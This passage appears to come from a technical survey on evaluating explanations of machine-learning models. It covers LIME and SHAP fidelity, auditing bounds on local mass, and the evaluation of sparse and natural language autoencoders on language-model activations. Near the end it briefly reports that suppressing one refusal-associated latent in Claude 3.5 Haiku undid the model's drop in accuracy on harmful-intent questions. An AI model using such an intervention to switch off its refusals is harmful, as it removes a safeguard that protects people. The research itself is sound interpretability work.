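*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports a simulation in which narrower neighbourhoods recovered the local structure more clearly, but it notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width when the structure is unknown. Narrow neighbourhoods also contain few copies. With only ten features, the chance that a copy matches the input's bracket on all of them is $1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million. A very narrow width would therefore base the explanation on a handful of the 5,000 copies, and a second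 run with different copies could give a different explanation.

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) trained a credit-scoring model on 100 variables and explained it with LIME. LIME gave many variables small coefficients and rated almost all of them as equally important. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which LIME computes over all 100 variables before it selects a few to show.

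The weights are probably only part of the reason. Equal weights replace local effects with average ones, but an important variable should still stand out from an irrelevant one on average. The model may really have relied a little on many similar variables, or sampling noise may have obscured the small coefficients. We can't tell which from one chart of a model whose true effects are unknown.

### Local mass and the three spheres

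Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study the size of the region directly. They treat a local explanation of a yes-or-no classifier $f$ as a pair: a region $R_x$ around the input $x$, and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should imitate $f$ there. Two numbers describe the pair:

$$\text{local loss} = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr], \qquad \text{local mass} = \Pr\bigl[x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

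where $x'$ is a random case from the data. The local loss is how often the explanation is wrong inside its region, and the local mass is the share of the data that falls in the region.

In the loan example, one could explain a refusal with the rule "the lender refuses everyone who earns less than 40 thousand and has missed a payment". Nobody who meets both conditions can score above 580, so the rule's local loss is zero. If 8% of applicants meet both conditions, the rule's local mass is 0.08.

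An explanation can easily have zero loss and still be useless, for example if its region contains only the applicant and so gives no information about anyone else. At the other extreme, if a simple classifier were accurate on all the data, the lender could use it instead of the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore don't treat high or low local mass as good in itself.

They use an artificial data set to show that an explanation may have to choose between high loss and tiny mass. The data lie on three concentric spheres, a third on each, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. The classifier answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball around the input and a linear classifier, which has one flat boundary. For any input on the outer sphere, they prove that

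$$\text{local loss} \geq \tfrac{1}{6} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{local mass} \leq 3^{1-d}$$

A large ball cuts through several spheres, and a flat boundary can't separate their curved surfaces. A small ball can avoid this, but it contains very little data. With $d$ features, cutting the radius of a small patch to a third divides its share of a sphere's surface by about $3^{d-1}$.

With 10 features, $3^{-9}$ is about 5 in 100,000, so a data set of 60,000 records would have about three in the region. With 20 features, $3^{-19}$ is about 9 in 10 billion. The alternative, an explanation with an error rate of at least 1/6, isn't much good either, since answering "yes" everywhere would be wrong on only 1/3 of the data.

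The theorem concerns one example, in which the gaps between the spheres depend on $d$. For a linear classifier, one explanation would cover all the data without error, even with 20 features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are also tiny for real images, because a map of important pixels in one photograph would hardly predict how the classifier labels another. This is plausible, but they do not measure local mass on real images.

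### Checking explanations from outside

Local mass also determines whether outsiders can check explanations. Suppose a group of loan applicants distrust the lender and pool their data, decisions and explanations. To test an explanation, they must compare its predictions with the lender's decisions for other applicants in its region. With 1,000 applicants, about 80 fall in the region of the rule above, which is enough for a rough check. On the three spheres with 10 features, an auditor would need about 20,000 cases to expect even one in a region of mass $3^{-9}$. With 20 features, the auditor would need more than a billion.

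An auditor could try to avoid this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't help in general. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss exceeds a limit $\gamma$, with a tolerance of $\epsilon$. If the smallest local mass is $\lambda$, then the number of cases $n$ must exceed

$$n > \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

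where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. With fewer cases, for any auditing method and almost any data distribution, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. This holds even for explanations as simple as the loan rule. In the other direction, they describe an auditing method whose data needs also grow in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so large regions do make auditing feasible.

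The lower bound applies to the worst case. Some explanations may be easier to check, but an auditor who doesn't trust the lender can't assume that they are. Passing the audit would also show only that the explanations match the model in their regions, and they could still mislead in other ways.

These limits apply to auditors who see only a random set of cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that a third party with access to the full model, its parameters or the training data could avoid them, but leave open exactly which access is needed. Even permission to run the model on chosen inputs would help, because the auditor could then create cases inside a region instead of waiting for them to appear. The auditor would also need to know which inputs are realistic, since local loss counts only cases that occur in the data. The training data could help the auditor judge this.

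Running the model to test its behavior can take a very large number of queries when there are many features. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether changing some features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. They assume that the output never changes by more than the input does. By their formula, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting such a sensitivity to one feature. For ten features changed together, they calculate that a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so 20 features would take roughly 200 million. Testing the 20 features separately would take only 100 queries, but would miss effects that appear only when several features change at once, as with the two substitutes in the three-feature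 model.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a reader can learn about a model from one explanation. The reader starts with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the real one might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the output at $x_0$ rules some of them out, and learning the explanation may rule out more:

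$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ has the same explanation at } x_0\}$$

They call an explanation informative if the second set has lower Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit meaningless data. One draws $n$ random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the model in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average score of that best match:

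$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the random label of input $x_i$. For example, take two fixed inputs and models that answer +1 or −1 on each. If all four combinations of answers are possible, some model always matches the labels and the complexity is 1. If an explanation rules out the model that answers −1 on both, the best match for the labels (−1, −1) gets one right and one wrong, which scores 0. The average falls to 0.75, so the explanation was informative.

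An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. Learning that a decision tree has zero gradient at $x_0$ rules out trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$, but the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before. An explanation can also have perfect fidelity without being informative. For example, "The score is 520 because the model gave 520" is true but gives the applicant no new information.

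The table shows when four kinds of explanation fail this test, and what restores their value.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how the output responds to tiny changes) | Any differentiable function with bounded output | The gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| Interventional SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
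| Anchor that is right less than 100% of the time | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual (some input with a different decision) | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |

An anchor that is always right and a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest are both informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because each determines the model's decision throughout a region with positive local mass. Practical counterfactual algorithms usually search for a close counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the closest.

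The result for gradients is easy to see with a single feature. Suppose a lender's score is $2x + 0.1\sin(100x)$, where $x$ is income in thousands of euros. The score stays within 0.1 points of the line $2x$, but its gradient, $2 + 10\cos(100x)$, goes from 12 to −8 and back with every 63 euros of income. An applicant who learns that the gradient is −8 might expect to lose 80 points by earning 10,000 euros more, but would gain about 20.

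SHAP is harder to fool in this way because it also uses the model's outputs far from the input. However, interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If features are continuous, random cases almost never share a value with $x_0$, so a deep tree can fit those cases with any labels and still produce the required SHAP values. The proof doesn't cover yes-or-no features, because many cases share their values.

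Günther and colleagues prove the same for additive models made of deep trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. SHAP did so well on these models in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests. Both findings are correct, because an exact contribution for an income of 30 thousand need not give any information about an income of 31 thousand if the model's output can jump in between.

The definition gives only a yes-or-no answer and doesn't measure how much a reader learns. It also depends heavily on $\mathcal{F}$. A trained model is hardly an arbitrary deep tree, and readers who know more about the model can learn more from the same explanation.

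### Different models with the same attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a related result for attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over reference inputs. Linear attributions treat each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

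Consider two models that score applicants by income alone, joined up from straight lines between these points:

| Income (thousand euros) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 600 |
| 45 | 610 | 630 |
| 50 | 620 | 620 |
| 55 | 630 | 610 |
| 70 | 600 | 600 |

With reference applicants who earn 30 and 70 thousand, the average output is 600 for both models A and B. An applicant who earns 50 thousand scores 620 in both, so income gets an attribution of +20 in each. But a small rise in income increases the score in A and reduces it in B, and the applicant can't tell from the attribution which will happen.

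The theorem extends this to any two ways in which the output might depend on one feature within a chosen distance of the input. It assumes that the features are continuous, that some reference inputs lie outside that distance, and that the possible models include ones that behave in either way nearby and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. For any rule that uses only the attributions to decide between the two behaviours,

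$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Specificity and sensitivity are the rates at which the rule correctly identifies the first and the second behaviour, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin achieves the same total. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible model. It doesn't show that SHAP values are useless for a particular trained network, or that a reader who has other information about the network can do no better than chance.

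Experiments suggest the problem is common in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions in almost all cases. Gradients and a version of LIME that sampled close to the input did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but all the methods were near chance on images.

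People use SHAP to predict the effect of small changes, although it compares an applicant with a reference population and was arguably never meant for that purpose. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) show how distant inputs can affect a SHAP value even when all features are independent. Suppose a lender scores tenants by income and homeowners by savings, at 2 points per thousand euros, and half of the applicants own their homes. A tenant has savings 10 thousand euros above average. If SHAP sets savings to the tenant's value before it sets home ownership, the score is still averaged over tenants and homeowners, so savings add 10 points. If it sets savings afterwards, they add nothing. SHAP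 averages the two cases and gives savings +5, although no change in savings would affect this tenant's score. Amoukou and Brunel find that LIME also has trouble identifying the locally relevant features in models like this.

### Many features or a complex model

These results are easy to lump together as a "curse of dimensionality", but several of them hold with only one feature.

| Problem | Effect of many features | Effect of the model |
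|---|---|---|
| LIME reports average effects in place of local ones | Makes the weights nearly equal | Harmless if the model is linear |
| Accurate regions contain almost no data | Shrinks local mass exponentially | Needs curved boundaries, and a linear model escapes |
| Outsiders can't check explanations | Matters only through local mass | Matters only through local mass |
| Explanations are uninformative | None needed | The possible models must be able to change abruptly |
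| SHAP can't reveal the effect of small changes | None needed | The possible models must be able to bend |
| Testing combinations of features takes too many queries | Raises the number exponentially | Smoother models need fewer queries |

Using fewer features would therefore help with the weights, local mass and queries, but it would not make an explanation of an erratic model informative. Simplifying the model helps with more of these problems, since a linear model avoids nearly all of them even with 1,000 features.

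### Fewer dimensions, smoother models and larger regions

Real data may vary along far fewer dimensions than it has columns. If ten hidden factors determine 1,000 columns, distances between real records might vary by 22% instead of 2.2%, and the region around each record would contain more data. LIME's default version would benefit little because it draws each feature independently, which spreads its copies over all 1,000 dimensions.

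Interventional SHAP may even do worse on such data. In an example from Günther and colleagues, two features are always equal. Inputs where they differ never occur, but the model's outputs for those inputs still affect the SHAP values, so SHAP can be uninformative. SHAP is informative if the data cover all feature combinations and the model is constant within each cell of a known grid.

Smoothness is a better defence for gradients. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error of a prediction made from the gradient at $x$ is limited:

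$$\bigl|f(y) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot(y - x)\bigr| \leq \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert y - x\rVert^2$$

This is less useful when other cases are farther away, and distances grow with the number of features. With $d$ features, two random points from the Gaussian distribution are a squared distance of about $2d$ apart. To guarantee predictions within 0.1 at that distance, $\beta$ must be at most 0.01 with 10 features and 0.0001 with 1,000. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, but say it is unclear how smooth a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice. They also show that, for models with bounded gradients, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes slowly within a stated radius.

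They conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. Other kinds of knowledge about the model can help too. Suppose a lender guaranteed that a higher income could never lower the score, a constraint like the one Nair and colleagues put on late payments. A refused applicant given the counterfactual that an income of 45 thousand euros would be enough for approval, with everything else unchanged, would then know that any higher income would also be enough.

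Explanations can also cover larger regions from the start. The loan rule depends on only two features, so its local mass would remain 8% if the model had 1,000. Amoukou and Brunel propose a method, R-LOCO, that looks for groups of inputs for which the same features matter:

1. Train one predictor on all the features and further predictors that each leave out one feature.
2. For each record, measure how much worse the prediction gets without each feature.
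3. Group the records by these measurements.
4. Give every member of a group the group's average importance for each feature.

If this produced ten groups of equal size, each would have a local mass of 0.1, and an auditor with 10,000 records would have about 1,000 to check in each group. Because the importances are averages over many records, standard statistical methods can also estimate their uncertainty.

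R-LOCO also has limitations. Like ROAR, it evaluates retrained models instead of the one in use. It also assigns each new input to a group by its distance from the group's members, and with 1,000 features, those distances may again be nearly the same for every group.

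## Measuring explanations built from a network's internal activations

All the explanations so far describe a model through its inputs. This often reveals little about language models, whose inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the token "Socrates" in a syllogism. If an attribution gives this token a high value, the model may have responded to its spelling, to its being a name, or to its role in the argument. Many researchers therefore write explanations in terms of a layer's activations, one for each token.

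### Why single units make poor features

An activation contains one number per unit (or neuron) of the layer. The units are therefore the obvious choice of features, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. This can happen just because the network stores its features along directions that don't line up with the units, like the rotated word embeddings discussed earlier. It can also happen because the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

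*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with three features in a layer of two units. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. The first unit has the value 1 for the first feature alone and −0.5 for either of the others alone, so it responds to all three. To recover a feature, we take the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, and replace a negative result with zero.

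| Features present | Activation | Values read back |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it is recovered exactly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, the result is the same as when none are. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

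Some units in real networks are interpretable on their own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that one neuron in a 70-million-parameter model detects French text. Disabling it raised the model's loss by 8%, but disabling a similar neuron in a model about 100 times larger raised the loss by only 0.2%.

### From an activation to a sparse code and back

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a larger set of features. It works in three steps:

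1. It takes an activation $a$ from one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, this is a list of 2,304 numbers.
2. An encoder turns $a$ into a much longer code $z$, for example with 73,728 entries, of which perhaps 160 are not zero. The entries are called latents, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero.
3. A decoder gives each latent a fixed direction, multiplies it by the latent's value, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat a$.

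Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,a + b_E), \qquad \hat a = W_D\,z + b_D$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ come from training. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large codes and pushes most latents to zero.

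The penalty also distorts the values of the latents that remain. Suppose $a$ has length 1 and points exactly along one latent's direction. A value of 1 for that latent would reconstruct $a$ perfectly, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the objective is lowest at 0.9.

An SAE's latents have no names, unlike the words that LIME uses to explain a text classifier, so somebody has to work out what each latent means after training.

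### Fidelity as recovered loss

The simplest fidelity score for an SAE is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. A second score measures the effect on the language model. Researchers replace the layer's activation with its reconstruction, let the model continue, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues define the loss recovered as

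$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss, $H^{*}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero.

Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0. The loss recovered is (2.3 − 12.0)/(2.0 − 12.0) = 97%, even though the 0.3 rise in loss lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 26% on average (using the geometric mean). If developers had needed ten times as much computing power to reduce the loss from 2.3 to 2.0, the reconstruction would undo that entire improvement.

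The score is high partly because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much. This removal rule gives the next layer an off-distribution input. If we instead replaced the activation with its average and the loss rose only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would score 90%. Shi and colleagues note that published studies use both rules, so their scores aren't comparable.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning one latent to each input and still provide no insight.

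### Comprehensibility as sparsity and label accuracy

Researchers usually measure an explanation's size by $L_0$, the average number of latents that fire on a token. They also test the latents' labels.

73,728 latents are too many for people to label by hand, so language models write and test the labels. In SAEBench, GPT-4o mini writes a description of a latent based on texts on which it fires. The model then gets 14 new texts, ten chosen at random and four on which the latent fires, and uses the description to predict which texts make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. This resembles the simulation tests with people, except that the judge predicts whether a latent fires instead of predicting the model's output.

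High accuracy on this test can be misleading. Random texts rarely activate a given latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 10 times out of 14, or 71%. The test can also fail to show that a latent has more than one meaning. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that activates on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, both of which are rare. If the sampled texts include only Socrates, the label "Socrates" looks perfect.

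### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures. These included loss recovered, label accuracy, whether a single latent can detect a known concept, and whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

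SAEs with more latents generally did better on the two standard criteria, loss recovered and label quality, but most types became worse at keeping concepts separate as they grew. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which did best on five of the eight measures, although its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of some other types.

Some of Matryoshka's lead rests on doubtful measures. Chanin audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that two of its measures, which test how deleting latents affects simple classifiers, should not be used. Shi and colleagues report that one of them ranked a dictionary with exactly correct features and values below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Matryoshka's five wins include both measures, but this criticism does not affect the other three.

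### Random controls and simple alternatives

If a score shows that an SAE has found a network's real features, an SAE that couldn't have found them should score badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The task was therefore possible, but good reconstruction did not show which SAE had succeeded.

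They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These controls scored close to ordinary SAEs on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept with one latent (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the control that came closest was also the least random. Its decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves room for a lot of learning. With frozen decoder directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.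 Concept detection with one latent barely got worse, so that measure does look weak. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with random parameters. In many settings, label accuracy and reconstruction were similar to those for trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations, so a latent can fire on one word and get an accurate label.

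Tests with a known answer can distinguish trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues report an experiment on a network trained to predict chess moves. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from latents, compared with 0.01 for a random network. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored higher, at 0.98.

Such classifiers are a strong alternative when someone knows in advance which concept to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than them on average in each of four conditions: when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model towards a concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239,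 and SAE latents scored 0.165. When Jørgensen and Hansen chose the latents using labelled examples instead of the automatic labels, SAEs did much better, though still worse than prompting, so the latents were apparently more useful than their labels indicated.

### Hidden mixtures and duplicates

Most label scores are averages that count every latent equally, although a few latents account for much of the activation. Zhang and Wang therefore sorted latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. They also used a harder label test, in which the judge sees three texts, one that activates the latent weakly, one moderately and one strongly, and ranks them using only the label. A random ranking would be correct one time in six.

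Across more than 600 SAEs in seven families, the judge ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small. It appeared in 65% of the individual SAEs but was absent in two of the seven families. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, defined as latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with their own. In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

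A pair of latents from an SAE on Pythia-160M shows why duplicates matter. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet when Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to activations in a set of test prompts, the same word, "aim", usually became more likely. A reader who knew only when the two latents fire would think they had different functions.

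Dominance measures only how strongly a latent fires, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. Researchers have to intervene on latents to find out which ones matter. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which a sparse autoencoder devoted 593 latents to a high-variance direction, but changing that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output.

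### What a latent does when it fires

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue that labels based on activating texts are only correlational, because they describe when a latent fires but not what would change if it didn't. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's interpretability team tested how much this matters. A language model had to pick out the latent with a given effect from groups of three to five that fired on similar texts. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only those texts and 0.381 when it also saw which later latents each latent influenced.

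Liu and Deng read a latent's effect from the network's parameters instead. To find which tokens the latent makes more likely, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. One latent in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". They count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, the model represents those tokens as similar in meaning, and the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

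About 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. These percentages don't measure the share of latents that mean something, because Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median of one layer, which let at most half of that layer's latents pass. Latents that fail may still do something useful, such as directing the model's attention to earlier tokens.

Running the model supported the method's predictions. Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic latents per layer and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than for a non-semantic latent of matched size that fired at the same position. The comparison somewhat favours semantic latents because Liu and Deng selected them for concentrating their effect on a few tokens.

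### When the assumptions about the features fail

An SAE's training objective is based on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that a network has one set of features, that each feature is a single direction, and that the right set gives the sparsest code.

**Splitting.** *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a "scientist" latent can split into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as an SAE grows. Each new label may be accurate, but a reader who wants to know whether the model is responding to scientists in general has to find all of these latents. Splitting doesn't prove that the network makes these distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated data with only two true features, and a random dictionary of 1,000 latents still achieved a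 better value of the training objective than the best dictionary of two.

The sparsity penalty can also cause absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. The token "short" has two relevant features, "starts with S" and "short". If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, using two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that token. Researchers found this in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short". The latent's label would look right on most examples, but an explanation for "short" would wrongly suggest that the model had not used the first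 letter.

**Features that are not single directions.** Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the language model Mistral-7B arranges the months in a ring, with December next to January. Moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A ring needs two dimensions. If a sparse autoencoder can use only one latent at a time and has $N$ latents spaced evenly around the ring, the largest reconstruction error is $\sin(\pi/N)$ times the ring's radius. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius requires 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% requires 315. If two latents can fire together, four latents can reconstruct the ring perfectly.

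Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature with $d$ dimensions and at most $k < d$ latents firing, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the feature's size and $\varepsilon$ the largest error allowed. In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 SAE latents that responded to the names of months. Twelve latents named after the months might suit many readers better than a ring, but they would not show that the model treats December and January as neighbours.

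SAEs of different sizes, or from different training runs, can describe the same activations with different latents, though the amount of overlap varies. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Leask and colleagues also trained a smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. It explained 55% of the variation in those directions by combining about four of its own latents per direction, so the large SAE's latents may not be basic units. In another study, the latents that reappeared in new runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. An explanation that relies on a latent found in only one run may reflect that run more than the network.

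### What newer variants fix

Researchers have changed the training to address several of these problems. The last row of the table comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, and the others from Shi and colleagues' survey.

| Variant | What changes | Improvement | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Separates whether a latent fires from how strongly | Removes most of the shrinkage caused by the penalty | People found the latents about as interpretable as before |
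| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and retrains unused ones | Only 7% of latents unused in an SAE with 16 million, compared with up to 90% in large SAEs without these measures | Every token gets the same number of latents |
| Matryoshka | Makes the first latents reconstruct the activation without the rest | Absorption falls from 0.49 to 0.05 on a first-letter test | Explained variance falls by 2 percentage points |
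| End-to-end | Trains the SAE to preserve the model's output | Less than 45% of the usual rise in loss at the same sparsity | The purest version learns different latents in each run |
| SASA | Gives each unit several directions instead of one | Keeps the ring of months together in one group and reduces absorption | Reconstruction is worse |

The best variant depends on the purpose. For example, the end-to-end version is a sensible choice for studying what affects the output, but a poor one for building a catalogue of latents that other researchers can reproduce.

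### What the latents have been useful for

The best evidence for SAEs comes from tasks in which people used the latents. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from data in which gender was enough to predict the answer, so it learned to rely on gender. They identified 67 latents in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier, and a person inspected each one and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents had no effect. This tests comprehensibility and fidelity together, since the edit could work only if the person understood the latents and the latents affected the output as expected. The same procedure raised accuracy from 18% to 50% in Gemma-2-2B, while a new classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords reached 87%. The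 keyword method reached 68% on Pythia, so neither approach was better on both models.

A single latent can also have a large effect. Anthropic's team found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the questions included a harmful intent. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal restored accuracy to 93%. The team did not measure what else the suppression changed.

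Latents can also make explanations of a model's internal steps much shorter. Marks and colleagues explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement with about 100 latents, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. However, these explanations also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which nobody could interpret, and removing some of these errors severely disrupted the model. Anthropic's researchers used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

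A simple classifier is usually the better tool for a concept that somebody can name in advance. SAEs have a clearer advantage in suggesting concepts that no one thought to test. For example, an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet produced latents that seemed to respond to flattery, deception and flaws in computer code. Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons with simple classifiers do not measure the value of such discoveries.

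## Explaining activations in plain language and testing the text by reconstruction

Somebody has to label a sparse autoencoder's latents after training, and the labels may be wrong. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this step by using English text to encode activations. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method and used it to examine Anthropic's Claude models. The method produces sentences that anyone can read and a score for how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original. The score does not measure whether the sentences are true, though it is easy to mistake it for such a measure.

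### How the round trip works

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the embedding of a word would normally go. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own final activation into a guess at the original. With all activations scaled to length 1, training minimises

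$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

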